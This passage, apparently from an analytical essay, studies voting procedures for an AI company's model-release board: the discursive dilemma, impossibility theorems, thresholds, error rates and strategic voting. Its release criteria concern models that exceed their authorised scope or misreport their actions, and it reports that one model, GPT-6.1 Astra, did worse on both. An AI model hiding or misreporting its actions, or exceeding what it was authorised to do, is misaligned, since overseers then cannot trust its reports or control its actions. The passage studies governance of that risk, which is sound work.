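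If a board's charter lists conditions that must all hold, voting on each condition separately instead of on the release itself makes release easier, even if the threshold stays the same. For example, a nine-member board might have three conditions, with three members rejecting only the first, three only the second and three only the third. Each condition then passes by six votes to three, and the board releases a model that all nine members think it should hold back.

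### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

One might hope for a cleverer procedure that lets the board vote on everything and still contradict itself never. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can meet five conditions at once, which List states as follows:

- *Pluralism*: the procedure works for every combination of views that members might hold, as long as each member is consistent.
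- *Anonymity*: as with quota rules, all members count equally.
- *Systematic responsiveness*: the result on each proposition depends only on the members' views on that proposition, and the same rule applies to all propositions.
- *Decisiveness*: the group accepts either each proposition or its negation.
- *Integrity*: everything the group accepts can be true together.

The theorem covers groups of three or more and propositions that are logically linked in the way two premises are linked to a conclusion. The first mirror case is enough to prove it for the board of nine. Suppose "release" means "A and B", and "no release" also counts as a proposition. Six members accept A, six accept B, and six accept "no release". Because the three propositions have equal support, anonymity and systematic responsiveness require the board to treat them alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself.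 If it rejects all three, decisiveness requires it to accept "not A", "not B" and "release", which is also a contradiction. The same happens under any rule that meets these conditions, whatever number of votes it requires.

Other odd-sized boards can have the same problem. If $(n-1)/2$ members accept both premises, one accepts only A, one accepts only B and the rest accept neither, then A, B and "no release" each have $(n+1)/2$ supporters. On a board with an even number of members, a problem can arise with just one premise. If the board splits equally on A, then A and "not A" have the same support.

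To have a workable procedure, a board must give up one of the five conditions or vote on fewer questions. Under the conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on the conclusion. The premise-based procedure gives up systematic responsiveness, since the board votes on the premises but not on the conclusion. Giving up anonymity can mean letting one person decide everything, which guarantees a consistent set of reasons but ignores the other eight members' opinions. Giving up integrity would leave the board with a contradictory record, which hardly anyone would defend.

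Pluralism is the condition that discussion might remove. Suppose the nine members can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is at one end and everyone who says no is at the other. The fifth member in line is then in the majority on every question, and because that member's views are consistent, the board's are too. List calls this pattern *unidimensional alignment* and suggests that deliberation may sometimes produce it.

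A board whose members differ only in how cautious they are would fit the pattern, but a board of specialists might not. If the security expert doubts only the security tests and the biologist doubts only the biological ones, their disagreement is the kind that produces the dilemma, and discussion could remove the dilemma only by changing someone's mind.

### The logical form of release conditions

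Real release conditions mix "and" with "or". For each of the three risks that OpenAI tracks, a model must either stay below the High level of capability or have sufficient safeguards. If $L_i$ means that the model is below the level for risk $i$, and $S_i$ now means that the safeguards against that risk suffice, the condition for a go is roughly

$$(L_1 \text{ or } S_1)\ \text{and}\ (L_2 \text{ or } S_2)\ \text{and}\ (L_3 \text{ or } S_3)$$

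At the High level, OpenAI's framework requires strong security controls and safeguards against misuse before the release of a model with dangerous biological abilities, but it lists only security controls for AI self-improvement. At the Critical level, OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Each $S_i$ can contain further alternatives. OpenAI might argue that malicious users can't get harmful help because the model refuses, because monitors would catch them in time, or because only trustworthy people have access. Another alternative depends on what competitors do. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it says so publicly, and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's.

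When the condition for release mixes "and" with "or", neither voting on the reasons nor voting on the release is always stricter. In an example limited to biological and cyber risks, A means that the model's biological capability is below the High level, B that the biological safeguards suffice, C that its cyber capability is below the High level, and D that the cyber safeguards suffice. Release requires (A or B) and (C or D). The first three columns of the table show which premises each group of members accepts. The table also includes a third option, in which the board votes on each risk as a whole, first on whether "A or B" holds and then on whether "C or D" holds.

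| Members 1–3 | Members 4–6 | Members 7–9 | Vote on each premise | Vote on each risk | Vote on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | A | C | go | go | no-go |
| A, C | B, C | C | no-go | go | go |
| A, C | B | D | no-go | go | no-go |

In the first row, A and C each have six votes, but only three members find both risks acceptable. In the second row, six members would release the model, but they split evenly between A and B, so neither passes.

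Voting risk by risk is never stricter than either alternative. If a majority favours release, the same majority finds every risk acceptable. And if at least one premise passes for each risk, a majority must find that risk acceptable. In the third row, voting risk by risk approves a model that both other procedures reject. A board could adopt this most lenient procedure without noticing, because asking about one risk at a time is a natural way to organise a meeting.

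OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives two reports on the premises and makes a recommendation on the conclusion, which is whether the model is "safe enough to deploy" (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). OpenAI does not say whether the group must first agree on each premise.

The mixture becomes simpler when nobody disputes the capability level. Once OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, the answer on cyber risk depended entirely on the safeguards. If the board agrees on the level for every risk, the remaining conditions must all hold, so voting on them separately is again never stricter than voting on release.

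### How often the procedures conflict

The proof above gives a quick way to calculate how often the procedures disagree when both premises are needed. A conflict occurs whenever both premises pass and the release does not, so

$$P(\text{conflict})=P(\text{A and B both pass})-P(\text{release passes})$$

List calculated this probability for groups of different sizes, assuming that members form their views independently and all have the same chance of holding each combination of views. The table gives some of List's results and adds figures for the board of nine, calculated with the same formula.

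| Chance that a member accepts both / only A / only B / neither | 3 members | 9 members | 31 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 30% / 25% / 25% / 20% | 11% | 29% | 50% | 71% |
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 22% | 55% | 91% | over 99% |
| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 13% | 28% | 28% | 16% |

In large groups, small differences in opinion have a large effect. As the group grows, the probability of a conflict between the two voting methods approaches 1 if a member is more likely than not to accept each premise but less likely than not to accept both. In the last row, most members accept both premises, so conflicts disappear as the group grows. On a board of nine, conflicts are common in every row.

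If all distributions of opinion are equally likely, the average chance of conflict approaches 12.5% as the group grows. List gives the same figure for cases where either of two premises is enough to establish the conclusion.

For a release board, it is more natural to start from how accurately members judge. If each member judges each condition correctly with probability 0.7, and the judgments are independent, the procedures conflict on 34% of models that meet both conditions, 6.5% of those that fail one and 0.9% of those that fail both. For models that meet every condition, the rate rises to 57% with three conditions and 62% with four. Which procedure is right more often depends on how many of the models are safe.

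These rates are probably too high for a real board. Directors who read the same test results tend to doubt the same premise, and a director who distrusts the company may reject everything. Both tendencies make it less common for some directors to reject only A while others reject only B.

There is some evidence that such patterns occur in real votes. List cites research on three environmental proposals that Californians voted on in 1990. Voters approved two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had chosen that combination. If a further decision had required exactly that combination, the separate votes would have met the condition even though almost nobody supported the combination.

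### Voting in sequence

A board can avoid contradictions by voting on one question at a time and treating each answer as binding. If earlier answers already settle a question, the board does not vote on it. The order can then decide the outcome. In the first mirror case, where the release needs both premises, the results are:

| Order of questions | A | B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, release | accepted by vote | accepted by vote | go, by logic |
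| Release, A, B | accepted by vote | rejected by logic | no-go, by vote |
| Release, B, A | rejected by logic | accepted by vote | no-go, by vote |

In the second row, the board officially records that the model misreports its actions, although six of nine members believe it reports them truthfully. The board inferred the misreporting from its own decision not to release the model.

Dietrich and List (2007) give a starker example in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*. A government must decide whether a country has weapons of mass destruction and whether to act against it. Voting in one order, the ministers find that there are no weapons and infer that they should not act. Voting in another, they decide to act and infer that the weapons exist. Dietrich and List prove that the result of sequential majority voting can depend on the order whenever the propositions include three or more that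 cannot all be true together, but could be if any one were dropped. A, B and "no release" form such a set, because any two of them can be true together.

If a board votes in sequence, its charter should therefore fix the order, with questions of fact before the decision. OpenAI's framework already does something similar, with its advisory group considering a model's capabilities before the sufficiency of its safeguards. But voting on the facts first amounts to the premise-based procedure, so the board could still release a model against the wishes of most of its members.

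### Different thresholds for different premises

That worry has a simple remedy, which is to demand more votes on the premises. Dietrich and List prove a general condition. Let $Z$ be a set of propositions that can't all be true, but that become consistent if one removes any one of them. If the board needs $m_p$ votes to accept proposition $p$, it avoids contradictions exactly when, for every such set,

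$$\sum_{p\in Z} m_p > n\,(|Z|-1)$$

Every consistent member rejects at least one proposition in $Z$, so the $n$ members can cast at most $n(|Z|-1)$ yes votes on the whole set. If the thresholds add up to more than that, the propositions can't all pass.

If five votes on the board of nine are enough for "no release", the thresholds for A and B must add up to at least 14 so that the board cannot approve both premises when a majority opposes the release. The board could require seven votes on each premise, or nine on the more important one and five on the other. With three premises, the thresholds must total at least 23, for instance eight, eight and seven.

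This prevents conflicts in only one direction. If all nine members accept B but only five accept A, a majority favours release, and A still falls short of seven votes. To prevent both kinds of conflict and always reach an answer, the thresholds must satisfy

$$m_A+m_B\geq m_R+9,\qquad m_R\geq m_A,\qquad m_R\geq m_B$$

where $m_R$ is the threshold for release and the board rejects whatever falls short. The only solution is nine votes for everything, which lets a single doubtful member stop the release. If either premise is enough, the only solution is one vote for everything, so a single optimist can release the model.

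The inequalities have no solution for OpenAI's mixed form. With two risks, they require the four premise thresholds to add up to at least $2m_R+18$ and at most $2m_R+2$. A board with conditions like these must accept some conflicts and can only choose which kind. If false gos are much worse than false no-gos, high thresholds on the premises are a sensible choice.

A board can also leave questions undecided. If it needs seven votes to accept any proposition, including "no release", its decisions on two premises and their conjunction never contradict each other. In the first mirror case it would decide nothing, because no proposition has more than six supporters, and the model would stay unreleased by default.

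### Distance-based rules

Another approach is to choose the consistent set of answers closest to the members' own answers. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2018) describes several such rules. The *median rule* chooses the consistent set with the smallest total *Hamming distance* to the members' sets. The Hamming distance between two sets is the number of questions on which they differ.

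In the first mirror case there are three questions (A, B and release) and four consistent sets of answers.

| Possible answers of the board | From the three who accept both | From the three who accept only A | From the three who accept only B | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B hold, go | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Only A holds, no-go | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Only B holds, no-go | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
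| Neither holds, no-go | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |

Three sets tie for first place, so the board needs another rule to break the tie. A go wins outright if one member who accepted only B switches to accepting both premises, and the result is a no-go if one member who accepted both switches to accepting only A.

The outcome also depends on the weight given to each question. If the release question counts twice, the total distance is 18 for the go and 15 for each of the two best no-gos, so the board holds the model back. Those two remain tied, so the board still can't say which premise failed. If the release question does not count at all, the median rule gives the same result as the premise-based procedure.

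Lang and colleagues also describe a *ranked agenda rule*, a sequential vote in which the proposition with the most support comes first. The chair then doesn't choose the order, but the rule needs a tie-break here too, since A, B and "no release" all have six supporters.

When two premises must both hold, directors can apply the median rule with equal weights without calculating distances. A charter could simply say that the board will release the model if more members accept both premises than reject A, and more accept both than reject B. This rule is at least as lenient as a majority vote on release and at least as strict as majority votes on the premises.

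## Which procedure makes fewer errors and which can be manipulated

Voting on the premises and voting on the release can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. If the model is in fact either safe or unsafe, one of those decisions is wrong, so a board can ask which procedure errs more often. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) makes this comparison for a committee deciding whether to give an academic a permanent post, which requires both good teaching and good research. The same analysis applies to the board of nine if release requires both A, "the model stays within its authorised scope", and B, "the model reports its actions truthfully".

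### The model of Bovens and Rabinowicz

Each premise is true with probability $q$, independently of the other. Every member judges each premise correctly with the same probability $p$, whether the premise is true or false. Members err independently of one another, and a member who is wrong about A is no more likely to be wrong about B.

The binomial formula from the discussion of thresholds gives the probability $B(r)$ that more than half of $n$ members vote yes when each votes yes with probability $r$. A majority then judges a single premise correctly with probability $M=B(p)$. Under the premise-based procedure, the board releases the model only if a majority accepts A and a majority accepts B. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a member votes for release only after accepting both premises. For example, if A is true and B is false, a member accepts both with probability $p(1-p)$, by being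 right about A and wrong about B.

| Premises that are true | Share of models | Chance of a go, premise-based | Chance of a go, conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | $q^2$ | $M^2$ | $B(p^2)$ |
| exactly one | $2q(1-q)$ | $M(1-M)$ | $B(p(1-p))$ |
| neither | $(1-q)^2$ | $(1-M)^2$ | $B((1-p)^2)$ |

With nine members and a competence of 0.7, $M$ is about 0.90. When both premises are true, the premise-based procedure approves the release 81% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 48%. When exactly one is false, the premise-based procedure wrongly approves it 8.9% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 2.4%. When both are false, the rates of wrongful approval are 1.0% and 0.05%, respectively.

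The conclusion-based procedure rejects so many safe models because a member must judge both premises correctly to support one. At a competence of 0.7, that happens 49% of the time, so each member is slightly more likely to vote against a safe model than for it. Adding members makes the procedure reject more safe models. With 101 members, it would approve only 42% of them, while the premise-based procedure would approve nearly all. List shows that, with two premises, adding members has this effect whenever competence lies between 0.5 and about 0.71, the square root of one half. Adding premises also leads to more rejections of safe models. With three premises and a competence of 0.7, nine members approve 73% of safe models by voting on the premises and 16% by voting on the release.

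### Right decisions and right reasons

Bovens and Rabinowicz distinguish reaching the right decision from reaching it for the right reasons, which means making no mistake about either premise. The premise-based procedure reaches the right decision for the right reasons with probability $M^2$, and the conclusion-based procedure with probability $B(p^2)$. $M^2$ is always at least as large, because whenever a majority is right about both premises, a majority is right about A and a majority is right about B. The converse can fail, since the majorities on A and B may consist of different people.

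For the board of nine, the probabilities are 81% and 48%, whichever premises are true. When exactly one premise is false, the conclusion-based procedure correctly withholds the model 97.6% of the time, but a majority of members judge both premises correctly in only 48% of cases. In the other cases where the model is correctly withheld, the majority against release depends on members who rejected only the true premise or rejected both.

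If only the decision matters, which procedure makes fewer errors depends on how many models are safe. When each premise is true half the time, the premise-based procedure decides correctly in 91% of cases and the conclusion-based procedure in 86%. The conclusion-based procedure does better when each premise is true less than 31% of the time, which means fewer than one model in ten is safe. Bovens and Rabinowicz found that small groups and low competence also favour it. In those conditions members make more mistakes, and two mistakes can still produce a correct no.

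List argues against judging a procedure by its overall share of correct decisions. A medical test that always comes back negative is nearly always right about a rare disease, yet it is useless. The same problem arises for the board of nine. If each premise is true 20% of the time, only 4% of models are safe. The premise-based procedure is then right in 95.8% of cases and the conclusion-based procedure in 97.1%, but a board that never released anything would be right in 96%. The rates at which a procedure releases unsafe models and rejects safe ones are therefore more informative than its overall accuracy.

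### A board that fears a false go

The overall share of correct decisions can also be misleading when most models are safe. Take the earlier example with a 300-billion-dollar harm, in which 95% of models are safe, and suppose that both premises are equally likely to fail. The premise-based procedure decides correctly in 82% of cases and the conclusion-based procedure in only 50%, but the expected cost per proposal is 1.50 billion dollars under the first and 0.85 billion under the second. Even never releasing anything costs less than voting on the premises, at 0.95 billion. The additional correct decisions from voting on the premises are mostly approvals of safe models, and their benefit is small here compared with the harm from the unsafe models it approves.

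The comparison changes once the board can raise its thresholds. The table gives the chance of a go decision in each situation and the expected cost in billions of dollars. The last row uses the median rule with equal weights from the previous section.

| Votes required | Both true | One false | Neither true | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five on each premise | 81.2% | 8.9% | 1.0% | 1.50 |
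| Six on each premise | 53.2% | 1.8% | 0.06% | 0.72 |
| Seven on each premise | 21.4% | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 0.78 |
| Five on release | 47.5% | 2.4% | 0.05% | 0.85 |
| Six on release | 23.5% | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 0.79 |
| Median rule | 57.3% | 3.0% | 0.08% | 0.85 |

Requiring six votes on each premise approves more safe models than a majority vote on release does, and fewer models with a single fault. So a board that fears a false go can still vote on the premises, but it should require more than a simple majority on each. Requiring seven votes on each premise would ensure that the board never released a model against the wishes of most members, but in this example the harm from holding back more safe models would outweigh the benefit.

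In *The doctrinal paradox*, Alabert and Farré (2021) compared a majority vote on each premise, a majority vote on release, and a rule identical to this median rule. Voting on the premises is the best of the three for every board size and every level of competence above one half if both kinds of error have equal weight, but any of the three can be best if the weights differ.

Alabert, Farré and Montes (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules for the Discursive Dilemma*, searched a much larger set of rules for the one that minimises a weighted mix of the two errors. They found that the best decision depends only on how many more members accept both premises than reject both, and how many more accept only A than only B. For a board of known size, these two differences give the same information as the vote totals on A and on B.

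If a member's judgments on the two premises are independent, then, surprisingly, the number of members who favour release adds no evidence about the model once the board knows the vote on each premise. Suppose that six of nine members accept both premises, A and B, and three accept neither. Six then favour release. If instead three accept both, three accept only A and three accept only B, only three favour release. Each premise passes by six to three in both cases, and the evidence about the model is equally strong. Few real directors would satisfy the independence assumption exactly.

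### Conditions of which one is enough

When either premise is enough to justify release, the comparison between the two procedures reverses. If neither premise is true, a vote on the premises wrongly approves the release 19% of the time and a vote on release does so 52% of the time, because a member who misjudges just one premise will favour release. If exactly one premise is true, a vote on the premises wrongly holds the model back in 8.9% of cases and a vote on release in 2.4%.

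A board that fears wrongly approving a release has a strong reason to vote separately on each alternative argument for safety. If the company argues that a model is safe either because it refuses dangerous requests or because monitors would catch the people making them, most directors may believe at least one of these arguments even though both are false.

### When members sense a fault but cannot locate it

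All these figures assume that members judge the premises well and derive their view on release from them. List describes a case in which members judge the conclusion better than the premises. A space agency's board must decide whether a shuttle is safe to fly, which requires every component to work. If one component is faulty, each expert may be likely to notice that something is wrong but unlikely to identify which component it is.

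Suppose the release of an AI model depends on three conditions, and one of them fails. Each director faults at most one condition, with a 40% chance of faulting the one that failed, a 15% chance for each of the other two, and a 30% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the board votes on release as a whole, it approves 9.9% of such models. If it votes on each condition separately by simple majority, it approves 72%, because the votes against are split among the three conditions. Requiring seven directors to find each condition met would cut this to 11%.

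This seems a realistic danger for AI models, since a director may distrust test results without being able to say which of them is wrong. A charter could add a premise such as "the model has no serious fault that the other conditions miss". But directors who are unsure where the fault is would probably all vote against that premise, so the vote on it would work much like a vote on release.

### Premises that are not independent

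Faults in a model may have a common cause, so a model that hides what it has done may also be more likely to exceed its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did worse than its predecessor on both. Such a connection changes how often each situation arises, but not the chance of a decision to release in that situation.

In the example with a 300-billion-dollar harm, suppose that unsafe models always fail both conditions. Voting on the premises by simple majority then costs 0.32 billion dollars per proposal, compared with 0.51 billion for voting on release. Voting on the premises is better here even for a board that fears a false go, because it rarely approves a model that fails both conditions. If unsafe models always fail exactly one condition, voting on release is still better.

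Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, proved that if members are right more often than not, majority votes on the premises are more likely to judge every premise correctly than any other unbiased procedure. An unbiased procedure treats accepting and rejecting a premise symmetrically. The result holds however the premises are related and however likely they are to be true.

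The proof compares procedures when all situations are equally likely, which is enough because an unbiased procedure is equally reliable in every situation. The best guess is then the one that the votes support most strongly. Because judgments are independent, that guess follows the majority on each premise.

The theorem does not cover the rule that requires six votes on each premise, which is deliberately biased against release. It also still assumes that a member's judgments of different premises are independent. If every member accepts both premises or rejects both, out of trust or distrust of the company, the two procedures always give the same result.

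Hartmann and Sprenger also considered a vote on complete positions, such as "A holds but B does not", in which the position with the most supporters wins. In their calculations, this method was often only slightly less reliable than voting on the premises. A board that finds it awkward to split a proposal into parts could use it with little loss of accuracy.

### Members who share an aim

Members may also adjust their votes to the procedure, even when they all want the right decision. de Clippel and Eliaz (2015), in *Premise-based versus outcome-based information aggregation*, studied members who agree on when a release would be right but hold different evidence. Each member votes to best serve the common aim, given how the others vote. They found that for any number of members and any required majority short of unanimity, voting on the premises can do at least as well as voting on the outcome.

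Voting on the premises, done in the best way, makes no more errors than voting on release, because members can always use it to imitate a vote on release. Those who would have voted yes give answers on the premises that justify release, and those who would have voted no give answers that do not. Members can also vote on the premises in other ways, which can be better. In one example from de Clippel and Eliaz, three members decide on a proposal that should pass if at least two of three premises hold. They err at least 17.2% of the time if they vote on the outcome, but only 12.5% of the time if they vote honestly on the premises.

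This advantage nearly always becomes negligible in large groups, but a board of nine is not large. The result also holds when members consider a false go much worse than a false no-go. However, it does not guarantee that directors will find the best way of voting, and de Clippel and Eliaz leave out discussion among members.

Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014) found in *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth* that a rule with a separate threshold for each premise uses all the members' private information in some cases but not in others. Separate thresholds fall short in the example with a 300-billion-dollar harm. The ideal rule there requires at least six votes on each premise and at least seven on one of them, because two narrow majorities together leave too much risk. It costs 0.70 billion dollars per proposal, only slightly less than the 0.72 billion for the simpler rule of six votes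 on each.

De Clippel and Eliaz object that whoever sets such thresholds has to know precisely how competent the members are and how serious the possible errors are, and would have to change the rule whenever either changed. A charter has to last for years, so roughly suitable thresholds are probably the best one can hope for.

### Denying a premise one believes

Members may instead care most about getting the decision they want. Suppose a release requires two premises, A and B. Four of the nine directors accept both, one accepts only A, one accepts only B and three accept neither. Each premise passes by five votes to four, so the board releases the model, although five directors oppose the release.

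The director who accepts only A believes that the model stays within its authorised scope but misreports its actions. If she votes honestly, the board releases a model that she considers dangerous. If she votes against A despite believing it, A fails by four votes to five and the model stays unreleased. The board then records that the model exceeds its scope, which most directors do not believe, and the company may spend months fixing the wrong fault.

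She could not gain this way if the board voted only on release. Her honest vote would be no, and voting yes could only help the side she opposes.

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate a vote from the incentive to do so. A member has an opportunity if they can change the board's answer to a question to match their own by misstating some judgment. Dietrich and List prove that a procedure offers no such opportunity exactly when the result on each question depends only on the votes on that question and an additional yes never turns acceptance into rejection. The premise-based procedure fails this test because the votes on A and B decide whether the model is released.

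They also prove that if the board must always give complete and consistent answers on the premises and the release, and each answer could go either way, the only procedure that rules out manipulation is one that makes a single member a dictator. Voting only on release avoids this result because it leaves the premises undecided.

A member who can manipulate the vote has an incentive to do so only if they care about the question it would affect. Dietrich and List call members *reason-oriented* if they want the board's answers on the premises to match their own, whatever that means for the release. These members have no reason to misstate their views on a premise. *Outcome-oriented* members care only whether the board's decision on release matches their own view. Their best strategy is to accept every premise if they favour release and reject every premise if they oppose it.

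If all nine directors are outcome-oriented, their votes on the premises repeat their votes on release. The board still appears to be deciding on reasons, but it approves 48% of safe models, compared with 81% under honest voting, and 2.4% of models with one fault, compared with 8.9%. If the charter requires six votes on each premise, outcome-oriented voting reduces the share of safe models approved from 53% to 23%. A company that raises its thresholds because it expects honest votes on the premises could end up with a far stricter board than it intended.

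Who can gain by misstating their views depends on how the premises combine. If a release requires every premise, only opponents can gain, since supporters already accept them all. If one premise is enough, only supporters can gain, by endorsing arguments they do not believe. When neither premise is true, this raises the chance of a release from 19% to 52%. Commercial pressure would also push directors toward release, so safety arguments that would each justify a release alone need the closest scrutiny.

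A director who wants a release for the sake of the share price can vote yes whether the board votes on the premises or only on release. Dietrich and List point out that judging a claim to be true is different from wanting the group to accept it. Their example is the owner of an oil company who believes that emissions warm the planet but would pay higher taxes if a committee said so. Bovens and Rabinowicz suggest that voting on the premises might help with members who bring in private concerns, because a vote on the conclusion hides their reasoning.

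Discussion may also discourage false votes in two ways, according to List. Members who misstate their views in front of colleagues risk exposure. A director, for example, would find it awkward to deny what test results plainly show when the whole board has read them. Talking together may also lead members to think more about the group's purpose than about winning. List considers it an open question how far a group can rely on either effect.

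Whoever chooses the questions can manipulate the result without casting a false vote. Miyashita (2021), in *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice*, notes that someone who can't change the voting rule may still control the outcome by choosing which propositions go to a vote. If a release requires every condition to hold, a chief executive who wants it never does worse by having the board vote on each condition separately. If one argument is enough to justify the release, the executive never does worse by holding a single vote on the release itself. The charter should therefore fix the list of questions before anyone knows the test results.

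### Publishing the reasons

The case for voting on premises rests partly on accuracy, but Bovens and Rabinowicz also connect it to Pettit's view that citizens should be able to contest a public decision by questioning the reasons for it. If a company publishes its board's finding that the safeguards against misuse are sufficient, outside researchers can test that claim, whereas a report that the board voted seven to two gives them little to test.

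Hartmann and Sprenger describe two problems with making a right decision for the wrong reasons. Others may contest the decision, as when an unsuitable job applicant challenges a rejection because the employer gave a false reason for it. It can also damage the decision-maker's reputation. A journal may not send another paper to a referee who correctly recommended rejection but based the advice on a mistaken objection.

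A release board also has a practical reason to identify the fault correctly, because the company will try to repair whatever fault the board names and then propose the model again. If exactly one premise is false, majority votes on the premises reject it and accept the other 81% of the time. If the board votes only on release, the engineers can't tell from the result which premise failed.

The opposing view, which List contrasts with the demand for public reasons, is that members only have to agree on what to do. Bovens and Rabinowicz also reply to those who value reasons, with a point they credit to Peter Pagin. If knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable method, as one account holds, then the conclusion-based procedure would be the better source of collective knowledge wherever it is more reliable.

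The argument that board members should agree on their reasons is stronger for a decision to release a model than for a decision to hold it back, because a release exposes other people to a risk. Holding a model back when members have different reasons does less harm, since the company can investigate each reason before it proposes the model again.

When release requires every premise, the board can vote on release and still publish agreed reasons for each decision to release, since any majority for release includes a majority for each premise. When one premise is enough, a vote on release may leave the board without an agreed reason. A charter could cover both cases by requiring a majority for release and majorities for enough premises to justify it. This rule is always at least as strict as either procedure alone. In the example where both premises are necessary, it gives the same results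 as a vote on release, so it costs 0.85 billion dollars per proposal, compared with 0.72 billion for requiring six votes on each premise. In exchange, directors who care only about the outcome could not change the result by misstating their views on those premises.

A board that votes only on release can still record what each director thinks of each premise. Since those answers would not affect the decision, an outcome-oriented director would have less reason to falsify them, although some directors might still want their recorded reasons to fit their vote. The company would learn which faults to investigate, and if it later found out which premises were true, it could see which directors had judged them correctly.

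## Abstaining on some questions and voting on others

A board that votes on each premise separately expects every director to judge every question, but few people are equally good at judging all of them. A biosecurity expert may know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen but have no informed view on whether it is honest about its own conduct. That is a question for specialists in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. This director could vote on biosecurity and abstain on alignment. The comparisons of the two procedures so far do not cover this case because they assume that every director votes on every question.

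In the examples here, premise A is "the model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon" and premise B is "the model reports its actions truthfully". A release requires both.

### What a partial answer implies about release

A director who rejects A has settled the question of release, whatever they think of B, but one who accepts A and abstains on B has left it open. Christoff and Grossi's *Liquid Democracy* (2018) calls a member's answers *closed* if the member votes on every question that their other answers settle. This includes premises settled by a vote on release, so a director who accepts A but votes against release is committed to rejecting B. A director can consistently vote against release and abstain on both premises, though, because they may be sure that at least one premise is false without knowing which.

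When a release requires both premises, a specialist who judges only one of them can conclude that the model should not be released, but never that it should. If all nine directors were specialists and voted on release strictly from their own answers, the board could never release anything, even if each director accepted the premise they had judged.

When either premise alone is enough to justify release, specialists who accept their premise can vote yes, but those who reject it can only abstain, because the other premise might still be true. If nine specialists each independently judge their premise correctly with probability 0.8, and neither premise is true, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will wrongly accept a premise. Under a majority of votes cast, a single yes would then release the model, because nobody votes no.

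A charter could let specialists vote yes on release because they trust their colleagues on the other premise. Their votes would then provide no evidence about that premise, although the count would make it look as if they did.

### One board, several decisions

Suppose that the board of nine has three biosecurity specialists, three alignment specialists and three generalists, who vote as follows.

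| Members | A | B | Implied view on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two biosecurity specialists | yes | abstain | open |
| One biosecurity specialist | no | abstain | no |
| Two alignment specialists | abstain | yes | open |
| One alignment specialist | abstain | no | no |
| One generalist | yes | no | no |
| One generalist | no | yes | no |
| One generalist | yes | yes | yes |
| **Total** | **4 yes, 2 no, 3 abstain** | **4 yes, 2 no, 3 abstain** | **1 yes, 4 no, 4 open** |

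The decision depends entirely on the rule.

| Rule | Count | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on each premise, majority of votes cast | 4 to 2 on each | go |
| Vote on each premise, majority of members present | 4 yes votes on each, 5 needed | no-go |
| Vote on release, majority of votes cast | 1 to 4 | no-go |
| Any of these with a quorum of seven votes cast on each question | 6 votes on each premise, 5 on release | no decision |
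| Only the specialists vote on their own premise | 2 to 1 on each | go |
| Median rule, counting implied views on release | the two closest sets of answers each reject one premise | no-go |

The one-to-four vote on release exaggerates the opposition. If the four directors whose view is open had also accepted the other premise, the release would have passed five to four.

Requiring a majority of members present has a different fault. If three of nine directors abstain on each premise because it is outside their field, five of the remaining six must accept it. A board that recruited more specialists would unintentionally make the rule stricter.

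The quorum is an even bigger problem. If specialists vote only on premises in their own fields, this board can never cast more than six votes on a premise, and a charter written for nine generalists would prevent it from ever deciding. The quorum for each premise should therefore count only the directors who are supposed to judge it, for instance five of those six.

Counting only votes cast can produce inconsistent decisions. Terzopoulou gives the example of a college board deciding whether to offer fresh fruit, which it can buy only from farm A or farm B. Of the members, 80% reject farm B and abstain on the other questions. The remaining 20% reject farm A, accept farm B and want the fruit. By a majority of votes cast, the board rejects both farms but promises fruit. This happens because different members decided different questions. The 80% outvoted the rest on farm B, while the 20% decided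 unanimously on farm A and the fruit because everyone else abstained. A release board avoids this problem if it derives the release decision from its votes on the premises instead of also voting on the release.

### The most accurate way to count partial answers

In *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, Terzopoulou and Endriss asked how a group should count such votes to have the best chance of being right. In their model, a decision requires two independent premises, each as likely to be true as false. A member who judges one premise is correct with probability $p_1$, and a member who judges both is correct on each with probability $p_2$. They assume that dividing attention lowers accuracy but members still do better than chance, so $\tfrac12 < p_2 < p_1 < 1$. Members err independently of one another.

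If the group judges A correctly with probability $M_A$ and B with probability $M_B$, its decision is correct with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{M_A M_B}{2}$$

This rises with both $M_A$ and $M_B$, so the group does best by judging each premise as accurately as it can and deriving the decision from those judgments. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that the best rule for each premise is a weighted majority, with the weights $w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ that Nitzan and Paroush derived for members of unequal competence. The value of $p$ is $p_1$ for a member who answered one premise and $p_2$ for a member who answered both. The number of questions a director answered is easy to observe, unlike competence itself.

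In one example, a hiring committee of three professors must judge two of a candidate's papers and will hire her only if both are excellent. One professor reads only the first paper and approves it. The other two read both papers, and each rejects the first and approves the second. On the first paper, the professor who read only that one outweighs the other two only if $w$ for someone who reads one paper is more than twice $w$ for someone who reads both. If the other two each have a competence of 0.7, that professor needs a competence above about 0.845.

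Suppose the directors on the board of nine have a competence of 0.8 when they judge one premise and 0.7 when they judge both. If the board counts a tie on a premise as a no, it gets these results.

| Who answers, and how the board counts | Go if both premises are true | Go if exactly one is false |
|---|---|---|
| All nine answer both; majority on each premise | 81.2% | 8.9% |
| Three answer A, three B, three both; majority of votes cast on each premise | 69.2% | 3.0% |
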